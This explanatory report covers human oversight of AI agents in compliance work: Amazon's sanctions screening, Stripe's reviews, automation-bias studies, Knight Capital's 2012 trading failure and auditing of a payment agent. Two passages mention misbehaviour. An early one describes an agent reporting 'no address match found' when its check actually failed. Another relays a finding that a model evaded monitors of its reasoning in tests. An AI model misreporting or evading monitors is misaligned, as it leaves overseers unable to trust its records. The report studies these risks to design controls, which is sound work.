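In sanctions screening, such an omission could stop the evidence condition from working. If the maps tool fails while the address agent is checking the seller, and the agent reports "no address match found" instead of "address check failed", the recommendation agent receives what looks like useful evidence that the two men are different. The fixed graph can't catch this error because it ensures only that all four agents report, not that they complete their checks.

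The company should therefore record failures without relying on the agent to report them. The maps tool can write its own result to the log, and the orchestration software can send the case to a person if a required search has failed. Amazon traces every tool call and recommends thorough error handling, so it already has much of what this would require. It doesn't say whether a failed call automatically prevents the agents from closing a case.

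Amazon also logs each step of the agents' reasoning so auditors can see how they reached a conclusion. These logs help auditors find honest mistakes, but they are weaker evidence than a tool's own record. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. To check whether the address search succeeded, an auditor should look at what the maps tool returned.

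### Reviewing closed cases at random

As with the credit agent, the remedy for confident mistakes is to have people rework some of the cases the agents have closed. Amazon describes audit trails and checks on whether its agents follow the procedures, but it doesn't describe a random review of closed cases. Such a review could work as follows.

Each day, ordinary software would draw a random sample of closed cases for people to check. The agents must not be able to influence or predict which cases it picks. The sample should include both cleared customers and confirmed matches, because wrongly clearing a customer breaks the law and wrongly confirming a match harms an innocent person. The rarer the errors the company needs to detect, the larger the sample must be.

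Investigators would receive these cases mixed in with the escalated ones, without the agents' recommendation or confidence score. If they saw "different people, 98% confident", automation bias would make them more likely to agree. They would record their own decision before comparing it with the agents'. A second investigator could settle any disagreement, because the first investigator may be wrong.

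The results would let Amazon estimate how many automatic decisions are wrong. It could also group the sampled cases by confidence and check whether decisions made with 98% confidence are right about 98% of the time. If they are right only 90% of the time, Amazon could adjust the scores, raise the threshold, or stop closing that type of case automatically.

A purely random sample may contain very few dangerous cases, so the company could check a larger share of certain groups, such as customers with new identity documents or names in scripts that the agents handle less well. It would have to correct for the uneven sampling when calculating the overall error rate. It should also keep a small random sample of everything else, because otherwise reviewers would check only the groups where someone already expected problems.

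When reviewers find a mistake, they should look for others like it. If the address agent misread one Cyrillic address, Amazon could use its logs to find and reopen every case in which the agent handled a similar address. This may prevent more harm than correcting the original case.

Even a careful investigator may accept the forged passport if it is the only evidence in the file. At least some reviews therefore need information from outside the file, such as confirmation from the authority that supposedly issued the document. This takes longer than reading the agents' summary, so it is probably the first step reviewers will skip if their company measures them mainly by speed.

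Sampling closed cases also misses the customers whom the screening engine or the filter never passed to the agents. Amazon could sample the filter's discarded matches in the same way. Planted tests would work better for the engine, because a random sample of 2 billion daily transactions would almost never contain a sanctioned customer. OFAC advised companies that rely heavily on automated screening to account for common misspellings, and suggested routine testing to find deficiencies. Amazon could enter fictitious customers with listed names and addresses, some spelled correctly and others altered as real customers alter them, and count how many become cases.

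## Stripe's compliance reviews: a person answers every question

Amazon's investigators never see the cases that its agents close with confidence, so a confident mistake can go unnoticed. The payments company Stripe has a person answer every question in its compliance reviews and uses agents only for research. In June 2026, Phillippi and Cui reported that this arrangement had cut the median time to handle a review by 26%. They did not report whether reviewers now make better or worse decisions.

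The reviews look for signs of financial crime among Stripe's customers. ZenML's *AI-Powered Compliance Investigation Agents for Enhanced Due Diligence* (2025), a summary of a talk by the same team, describes them as the closer checks that financial-crime rules require for some businesses. Skilled analysts had been spending up to 80% of their time gathering documents from separate systems. They also had to keep switching between sets of rules, since a business in California is much easier to assess than one with layers of owners in Singapore.

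### A review in small questions

Stripe's engineers did not trust one agent with a whole review, because it would spend too much time on some parts and too little on others. They divided the review into small questions and recorded which questions depend on the answers to others. Here is an invented example for a shop that sells phone cases.

| Question | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Who owns the shop? | Nothing |
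| 2. What does it sell? | Nothing |
| 3. Do reports of financial crime mention any owner? | 1 |
| 4. Do its payments fit what it sells? | 2 |
| 5. How risky is this customer? | 1 to 4 |

The agent's findings appear next to a question as research, and the reviewer has to enter the answer. The agent uses only the reviewer's answer when it researches later questions. For example, if the agent names the wrong owner and the reviewer corrects the name, the agent will search for crime reports about the right person.

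But if the reviewer accepts the wrong name, the search will probably find nothing, and the reviewer will be reassured by an accurate report about someone else. Small error rates also add up. If one in 100 of the answers a reviewer accepts is wrong, and the errors are independent, about 18% of reviews with 20 questions will contain at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.99²⁰).

So far, the agents have mostly worked on questions like the first two. Stripe started with research that an agent can finish before the reviewer opens the case, and ZenML attributes most of the 26% to this. The published result therefore hardly tests how well answers carry over from one question to the next.

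### How an agent researches a question

The agents use a method called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. An agent that has to find the owner of the phone-case shop might proceed like this:

1. The model reasons that the company register should list the owner, and requests a search.
2. The software pauses the model, runs the search and returns the result, which is that a holding company owns all the shares.
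3. The model reasons that it needs the people behind the holding company, and requests another search.
4. The software returns two names.
5. The model decides that it has enough information and writes its answer.

Ordinary code runs each search and inserts the result, so the model can't invent what the register returned. It can still misread the result or stop searching too early, for instance if one of the two people holds the shares for someone else.

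The model rereads everything so far at each turn. If every turn adds a page, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 pages over ten turns but only six over three. This is one reason to keep the questions small. Stripe also saves 60% of the cost by reusing the model's processing of text that hasn't changed.

Small questions are easier to test too. Before reviewers see an agent's research on a question in live cases, people check it against the standard Stripe expects of human work. Stripe is considering using a model to discard obviously bad versions, but people would still decide whether an agent is good enough. The company hasn't published the pass mark or the test results.

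Stripe stores the full log of every run, including each tool call, its result and the agent's reasons. An auditor could use the log to find, for example, that the agent had read an out-of-date register entry. Phillippi and Cui don't say whether Stripe also records if the reviewer opened that entry before agreeing with the agent.

### What the 26% and the 96% measure

A median can fall a lot while the total workload hardly changes. Suppose five reviews used to take 20, 40, 50, 90 and 300 minutes and now take 15, 30, 37, 90 and 313. The median falls by 26%, from 50 to 37, but the total falls by only 3%. ZenML calls Stripe's 26% figure an average, so Stripe's total saving may be much closer to 26% than in this example.

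Reviewers rate the agents' work in the review software, and the second published result is that they rated it helpful more than 96% of the time. A wrong answer that convinced the reviewer would presumably also get a good rating, so the figure can't show how much of the research was correct.

Time saved has a similar weakness as a measure. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst has saved more time but left two wrong figures for someone to deal with later.

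Lijo therefore proposes reporting the saving together with the extra errors, and calculating how much an error can cost before the tool stops being worthwhile:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task / extra errors per task

If the average Stripe review fell from 100 minutes to 74 but one more review in 100 ended in a wrong decision, Stripe would save 26 / 0.01 = 2,600 minutes, or about 43 hours, for each extra error. The trade would be worthwhile only if an error did less harm than that time is worth, and clearing a money launderer could easily do more. If the agents also prevent some mistakes, total errors could fall, and Stripe would gain both time and accuracy. The published figures are compatible with either result.

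They also fit two explanations for the speed. If analysts spent 80% of their time gathering documents and all the savings came from that work, the agents removed about a third of it, which is plausible and harmless. But some of the savings may come from reviewers thinking less about each answer. To find out, Stripe could randomly assign cases to reviewers with and without the agents' research, then have experts judge the decisions without knowing which reviewers had it.

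### What people do with wrong advice

According to ZenML, Stripe's team believes that reviewers would abandon an agent that was helpful only 30% to 80% of the time and do the research themselves. An agent that is nearly always helpful creates the opposite problem, automation bias, in which reviewers trust its output too readily.

This effect was large in a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the shares were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, and a real product with so many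 errors would probably lose its users' trust.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Both groups had good advice on the other three cases, so the difference on the cases with planted errors was probably about twice as large.

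However, the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may exist because physicians given faulty advice missed out on useful help, not because the errors misled them.

The experiment closest to Stripe's work is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 online workers checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each worker saw the report's table and the AI's figure, then accepted or rejected the figure. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by applying the written rules for what counts as an emission.

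This is worrying for compliance reviews, which depend heavily on rules. A reviewer can easily spot a misspelt owner's name, but has to know the local definition of ownership to notice that the agent has left an owner out. Stripe's reviewers are trained specialists and should do much better than online workers, though the physicians were specialists too. Beck and colleagues also found that workers spent almost the same time on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so Stripe couldn't rely on answer times to show which mistakes people had noticed.

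Not everyone defers to AI, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and US Military Academy cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was correct, so the share of incorrect advice that each group followed must be higher.

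*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found an even stronger reluctance in a reanalysis of ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong.

When people saw the AI's answer may explain much of the apparent contradiction between these results and the radiology study. In at least two of the ten datasets, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. Stripe's reviewers see the agent's research before they answer, so the results for radiologists and physicians are probably a better guide to how they behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias also varies with the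 task, the interface and how accountable people are. A reviewer who has to sign a risk rating may take more care than an online worker, but nobody has published a measurement of automation bias at Stripe.

### Why a better agent may not mean better decisions

If Stripe's agents make fewer mistakes next year, the final decisions may not improve as much. Lijo gives one reason, using a model of a reviewer who keeps checking only while the expected benefit exceeds the time it takes. In this model, checking stops being worthwhile when the chance that an error remains has fallen to

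q† = κ / (c − R)

Here κ is the average time a reviewer takes to find an error when there is one, c is the loss from an error that gets through, and R is the time needed to fix an error the reviewer catches. With Lijo's example values of 5, 600 and 10 minutes, q† is about 0.85%. A reviewer who knows the agent's error rate and checks optimally will let errors through in about 0.85% of cases, whether the agent is wrong in 20% of cases or 5%. The more accurate agent saves checking time, but the final decisions are no more accurate.

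Only an agent that is wrong less than 0.85% of the time, or a change in the costs, would then help much. Stripe can most easily change κ. If each statement in the agent's answer linked to the line in the register that supports it, and this halved the time needed to find an error, q† would fall to about 0.42%. Stripe already stores the result of each search, so it could build these links.

Real reviewers may be further from the optimum, particularly if they think the agent is better than it is. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that had nine figures to check in each brief. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may react less sharply, but Stripe should still avoid presenting the 96% helpfulness rating to its reviewers as a measure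 of accuracy.

The remaining mistakes may also be harder to see. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition, people checked pairs of photographs that software had wrongly matched. Stricter settings produced fewer wrong matches, but the share that people detected was less than half as large at the strictest setting. Fewer mistakes can still get through overall. If the software's errors fell from 100 to 10 and the share that people caught fell from 60% to 25%, the number getting through would fall from 40 to seven or eight. But the reviewers would catch only two or three errors instead of 60, so a company that estimated their value from tests on an older system would overestimate it.

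### Answering before seeing the advice

Berger and colleagues tested a way of keeping people's judgments independent. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. When mistakes are independent, the accuracy of this arrangement is

p² (1 − a) + pa + pa(1 − p)

where p is the accuracy of each person and a is the accuracy of the AI. The first term covers cases where the AI is wrong and both people are right. The second covers those where the first person and the AI are both right, and the third those where the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right.

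In one of the datasets, people judged book reviews with 88% accuracy and the AI with 84%. The formula gives 95%, which is better than either alone. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with only 51% accuracy and the AI with 87%. The formula gives 69%, so the company would do better to leave people out, because independent answers only help when the people giving them are good at the task.

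Using the recorded decisions, Berger and colleagues found that the arrangement beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, both methods beat unaided people. In datasets where advised people outperformed the AI, independent answers raised accuracy further.

When the AI was wrong, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because people often made the same mistakes as the AI, and the second person rejected its wrong answer only 47% of the time. The arrangement was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Stripe keeps people in its reviews largely to catch the agents' mistakes, so it should be careful about giving an agent a vote. It could have the reviewer answer first and then compare that answer with the agent's, with a senior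 colleague examining the documents whenever the two differ.

If reviewers had to research every question from scratch, the agents would save no time. The system could instead show reviewers the documents the agent found but hide its conclusion until they had answered. The agent could still mislead them by missing a document, but they would have to interpret the evidence themselves.

### Planted errors, second opinions and reasons

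Airports have long used a method to keep screeners alert to things they almost never see. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that software inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage, tells screeners how they did, and records how many they find.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether this improves the search itself. Students looked for rare letters among similar shapes, and the researchers added extra trials with a known target, followed by feedback. In an experiment with 32 students, the share of ordinary targets they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. But in another experiment, where students looked for two letters, adding trials for only one of them did not help students find the other.

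Stripe would therefore have to plant the kinds of error it fears most. Misspelt names are easy to plant, but reviewers probably catch most of those already. An answer that omits an indirect owner or applies the wrong country's threshold would be a much better test. Planted cases also made up between a sixth and a quarter of all trials in the letter searches, which would be far too expensive for compliance reviews. At an affordable rate, Stripe could measure how many errors its reviewers miss, but it couldn't count on making them more alert.

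Measuring how many planted errors Stripe's reviewers catch would be valuable on its own. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers report the share of planted flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. It cites American medical laboratories, which have to test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. With 200 planted errors, Stripe could estimate its reviewers' catch rate to within about seven percentage points.

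Another remedy is to give reviewers a second opinion on the agent's answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged across three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, though with so few physicians the true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. A company that uses this method should check what happens when all three models miss an error, since a green light might then make reviewers less careful than no rating would.

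Asking for written reasons can backfire if only reviewers who disagree with the AI have to give them. In the emissions experiment, some workers had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed (68%, compared with 66% for the others). If Stripe's software required an explanation for every disagreement and only a click for agreement, it would probably have the same effect. Reviewers could instead name the document that supports their answer, whether they agree or disagree. Beck and colleagues didn't test this version. They found that offering a bonus to the most accurate workers made no difference.

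### What the remedies would cost

Suppose a review has 20 questions that each took five minutes by hand, or 100 minutes in total. Agents now research ten of them and the review takes 74 minutes, so each of those ten takes 2.4 minutes. The figures in the table are rough assumptions, except for the 26% saving and the rate of disagreement, which comes from the datasets of Berger and colleagues.

| Change | Assumption | Extra minutes per review |
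|---|---|---|
| Hide the agent's answer until the reviewer has answered | One more minute for each of the ten questions | 10 |
| Have a second person settle disagreements | 22% to 49% of the ten questions, at 3.4 minutes each | 7 to 17 |
| Name a supporting document for every answer | Half a minute for each of the ten questions | 5 |
| Plant errors in artificial reviews | One artificial review for every 50 real ones | 1.5 |
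| Show ratings from other models | Five seconds for each of the ten questions, plus closer checks of low ratings | At least 1 |

All five together would take up nearly all of the 26 minutes saved, or more. The planted errors should come first, because they take little time and would show whether Stripe needs the others. If reviewers caught 95% of them, the present design would be hard to criticise. If they caught 60%, Stripe could start hiding the agent's answer on the questions that most others depend on, such as who owns the business. Doing this for three questions would add about three minutes to a review.

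## Signing for an automated system: the US market access rule and Knight Capital

A compliance review at Stripe can wait while a person answers each question, but a stockbroker's order router may send more than a thousand orders a second. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each order would be over an hour behind after the first second, so software has to make the checks. Since 2011, the chief executives of many American brokers have had to certify every year that those checks comply with the law. The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of faulty trading about five months after its chief executive signed such a certificate.

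### What the rule requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers with market access, which Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* defines mainly as access to trading on an exchange as a member or subscriber. It covers orders a broker sends for customers or for itself, and orders customers send under the broker's name.

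The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the Knight case, sets out the main duties. A broker needs automatic controls that are "reasonably designed" to stop an order before it reaches the market if:

- it would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- its price or size is outside set limits, either alone or together with other orders over a short period
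- it appears to duplicate another order.

Other controls must be reasonably designed to ensure that the broker meets all its regulatory requirements. In SARC's terms, the three financial checks are hard constraints at the Pre-Action Gate. A report that detects an oversized order a minute after it is sent doesn't satisfy the rule.

The rule also requires the broker to keep a written description of its controls, regularly review whether they are effective, and fix problems promptly. At least once a year, the broker must review its trading business and document the review. The chief executive doesn't have to review individual orders but, according to an SEC compliance guide, certifies after the annual review that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

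### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders for different exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part.

The code replaced a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg from sending child orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router without testing whether Power Peg still worked, and it no longer did. The new code also reused the flag (a yes/no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

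From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to the router's servers in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. An order with the flag set would trigger the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

Signs of the mistake appeared at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Some early orders caused an internal system to send emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and 97 of them reached a group of Knight's staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

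When trading opened, the eighth server began sending child orders without stopping. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then started running Power Peg too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

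Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the software couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff also couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from, because several systems fed the same account.

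### The missing controls

Here are the main gaps that the SEC identified, with a comparable control for the manufacturer's supplier-payment agent.

| Missing at Knight | Comparable control for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| A comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it | Total payments on an invoice can't exceed the approved amount |
| A capital limit for the whole firm that blocked further orders | A daily cap on everything the agent pays |
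| A second person to check each installation | A comparison of the software on every server with the approved version |
| Error messages that reached someone who would act | Alerts that stay open until a named person responds |
| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | A named person who can stop the agent, and written grounds for doing so |

None of these is sophisticated. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident.

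Knight had controls against mistaken orders, but most of them ran before orders reached the router, which was the component that failed. The manufacturer's gate could have the same weakness, because it checks the payment that the agent proposes, and a separate program then sends the money. If a fault made that program send each approved payment ten times, the bank would make ten payments after the gate had correctly approved one. The unique key on each payment should prevent this, but only if the bank, or a final check just before it, refuses any key it has already received.

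Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders for some other reason.

### What was wrong with the certificate

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the market access rule. The rule requires the chief executive to certify that the firm's controls and procedures do comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error he hadn't noticed, and that he believed he was certifying compliance. It still found a violation, because a firm can have processes for complying and fail to comply.

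Even a correctly worded certificate would have been false, which was a bigger problem than the wording. Knight's compliance department had based its first assessment largely on a list of existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. In auditors' terms, it tested the controls' operation but neglected their design. Every control on the list could pass even though the router had no adequate control, and the department did not consider in that assessment what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

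Later reviews had the same gap. Some staff thought the procedures required them to evaluate the controls, while others thought they only had to confirm that controls existed. When the chief executive signed, the written description still omitted important systems, and he had been told that revisions were pending.

He also had a report with sub-certifications from eight senior employees, who all believed that Knight complied. Eight signatures add little assurance if they all rest on the same incomplete reviews. The finance director who signs for the payment agent should therefore ask colleagues for their test results as well as their signatures.

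Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order was against the firm alone and imposed no penalty on the chief executive.

### How auditors support a claim about controls

AS 2201, the audit standard for internal control, describes the kind of testing that Knight's certificate lacked. It comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The standard covers only controls over financial reporting, but its methods also suit the payment agent.

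To test design, an auditor usually does a walkthrough, following one transaction from start to finish with the same documents and software that the staff use. For the $48,000 payment, the auditor would start with the supplier's email and end with the bank's confirmation, asking at each step how money could reach a new account without a supervisor's approval. The auditor should then find the company card and the program that sends payments after the gate. At Knight, asking the same question about the last step before the exchange would probably have exposed the missing limit.

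The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test of a control's operation by the strength of the evidence they normally produce. The right-hand column applies each test to the rule that a supervisor must phone the supplier about a new account.

| Test, from weakest to strongest | For the phone call |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the supervisor whether the calls take place |
| Observation | Watch the supervisor handle several cases |
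| Inspection | Compare the approvals with the phone records |
| Re-performance | Phone the suppliers again and verify the accounts |

An auditor cannot conclude that a control works from inquiry alone or from the absence of errors in the accounts. If no fraudster tried to redirect a payment last year, the company would have lost nothing even with the new-account rule switched off.

Riskier controls need more evidence, and testing over a longer period provides more. The auditor's opinion on internal control concerns a single date, usually the end of the financial year. A company that repaired a broken control in September could therefore get a clean opinion in December if the new control had run long enough to test. But the finance director's statement covers January to December, so the director would have to disclose that the control was broken in the eight months before the repair.

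Automated controls can need fewer repeat tests. A supervisor may forget to make a call, but unchanged code that holds one payment to a new account will hold the next one too. The PCAOB therefore permits benchmarking, in which the auditor tests an automated control once and relies on that result in later years. The auditor must still verify that the control hasn't changed and keep testing the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations.

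The new-account rule is a good candidate. A few test payments to known and new accounts would show how the code behaves. But the rule's results also depend on the accuracy of the list of known accounts, just as the interest program in the PCAOB's example depends on its table of rates. The PCAOB also wants auditors to renew the baseline from time to time, because the business may change in ways that the control wasn't built for.

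### Why a language model needs more testing

This reasoning doesn't apply to the model that reads the invoices. It may read a smudged total correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth, so a single successful test shows only that it can get the answer right. The company may also be unable to confirm that the model hasn't changed, since a vendor can update it without telling customers.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) addresses both problems. COSO is a committee of five American accounting and auditing associations, and many US companies use its internal control framework. Because generative AI's outputs are probabilistic, COSO advises treating them as claims that need validation. It wants companies to control prompts, confidence thresholds and the sources a model searches as strictly as other system settings, with approvals, version history and a way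 to roll back changes. A significant change, including one by a vendor, should trigger a new risk assessment before it affects operations. The manufacturer would therefore need either a fixed model version or a contract that guarantees notice of changes.

How much evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI. In COSO's example, an AI matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves them using only its output. This counts as reliance, so the company should keep the prompt, the configuration, the model version, its reasons for choosing the sample, and a record of how it resolved exceptions. If the person responsible for the control repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample of them, COSO counts this as non-reliance and accepts less evidence. That seems too lenient when the person checks only a sample, because the company still depends on the AI for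 the rest.

COSO also suggests that companies may have to redefine a "control failure". Instead of a single pass or fail, they might set acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leakage, bias and other measures. Ranges are reasonable for reading invoices, where no model will be perfect and the match with the purchase order catches many mistakes. They would be a bad way to judge the new-account rule, which ordinary code can apply correctly every time. The company has to set the ranges before it sees the results, or it could adjust them until the system passed.

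One of COSO's cases shows why the timing of tests matters. A legal team used a model to find termination clauses in contracts, and a vendor's update to the text-recognition software made the results worse. The team found the problem through quarterly monitoring and went back to the old version within 24 hours, but by then the fault could have lasted almost three months. In another case, a model that estimated monthly expenses from past invoices missed an expense after a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, even though nobody had changed the model.

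The PCAOB has given much less guidance on AI. AS 2201 dates from 2007, and its section on benchmarking assumes software that doesn't vary, so for now an auditor who examines the payment agent has to adapt the standard. CalCPA, the association of California's accountants, says that the board's recent amendments on technology don't specifically cover AI, and that audit firms assume the existing standards allow its use with proper validation. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that board member Christina Ho said in November that the PCAOB had fallen behind, and that she called for clear principles on validating models and documenting their use. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) reports that the board's plans for 2026 included research into whether it needs to act on the growing use of technology-based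 tools by auditors and the companies they audit.

### How many correct cases support a claim

Random sampling can replace the single test. Suppose the agent gets a share p of its payments wrong, and the company checks n payments chosen at random. The chance that all of them are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

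(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n when p is small.

If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in twenty samples of size n would be free of errors. The manufacturer's agent makes about 200 payments a day, or 50,000 a year.

| Random payments checked, all correct | Error rate is below | Wrong payments in a year could be as many as |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 2,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
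| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

An error rate under 1% could still mean almost 500 wrong payments. A stronger claim requires more checks. At ten minutes each, 300 checks take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500 hours, about three months of one person's work. Any errors found also weaken the claim. With one wrong payment among 300, the company could claim only that the rate is below about 1.6%, and with two, below about 2.1%.

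When the model changes, the claim no longer holds for later payments. If the company checks 300 payments from January to June and the vendor replaces the model on 1 July, the sample provides no evidence about the second half of the year, though the new model may well be better. If the company had spread the 300 checks evenly over the year, it would have 150 for each version and could claim only "under 2%" for each. Changing the prompt can also void the claim. Running old invoices through the new version before the switch would catch serious faults, but the company would still need a fresh sample from live work.

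The formula also fails if the sample isn't random. A sample of 300 escalated payments would reveal nothing about the payments that no person saw, and the first 300 payments in January would miss a fault that began in March. The company also can't discard a sample that contains an error and draw another. If the true error rate were 1%, about one in twenty samples of 300 would contain no errors by chance, so a company that kept drawing would eventually get one.

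Even with a proper sample, the limit depends on how many errors the checkers catch. If they catch a share d of the errors, the limit rises to 3 / (n × d). With 300 clean cases, checkers who catch half the errors can support only a claim of "under 2%". At the 31% catch rate for rule-based errors in the emissions experiment, the limit would be 3.2%.

Finally, the result describes only the invoices that arrived during the period. A fraudster who discovers in December how to fool the model can send fifty false invoices in January, and last year's error rate would not predict those errors.

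### What the finance director could sign

A single missed phone call would make the director's original one-sentence attestation false, and the attestation omits the model that reads the invoices. A fuller statement might look like this (the results are invented).

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Supplier payments that the agent proposed. Company cards and payments entered by staff are not included. |
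| Version | Gate rules: version 14 all year. Language model: version A until 30 June, version B from 1 July. |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December |
| Design | In January and July, internal auditors followed payments from invoice to bank and found no way for the agent to bypass the gate. |
| New-account rule | Bank records show 412 payments to new accounts. The gate held all 412 for approval. |
| Phone calls | Phone records show a call to the supplier before 411 of the 412 approvals. |
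| Invoice reading | Checkers found no wrong supplier or amount in 300 random payments for each model version. This supports an error rate below 1% for each, at 95% confidence, if the checkers missed nothing. |
| Known exceptions | On 9 March a supervisor approved a payment without phoning. The supplier later confirmed the account. |

The lines on the new-account rule and the phone calls are the strongest, because the company compared every case with records that the agent doesn't write. With only 412 cases, there is no reason to sample. The line on invoice reading is weaker, and the director should not shorten it to "the agent reads invoices accurately".

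A control can be effective even if one of 412 calls was missed, so the director can still sign. Forty missed calls would be too many. By signing, the director does not claim that every invoice was genuine or that next year will go as well.

Under AS 2201, auditors may use other people's work only if those people are competent and objective. They may not use the work of anyone with a low degree of objectivity, however skilled. The head of accounts payable knows the agent best but also owns it, so someone else should choose and check the test samples.

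### Whether personal liability improves controls

The argument for making an executive sign is that it gives someone who can pay for repairs a personal reason to ask what needs repairing. The objection is that the executive will collect signatures from subordinates instead of asking, as happened at Knight.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, provides the longest experience with executive certification. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify its annual and quarterly reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. Section 404 also requires management to assess the company's financial controls every year, and larger companies need an auditor's opinion on those controls.

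*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compares companies that had to comply with that section with companies that could delay because they had less than $75 million of publicly held shares. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, which suggests that the requirement changed behaviour. But compliance was costly, and on balance the requirement reduced the market value of small companies. Executives in both groups had to certify their reports, so the study is evidence about assessing and testing controls rather than about the signature.

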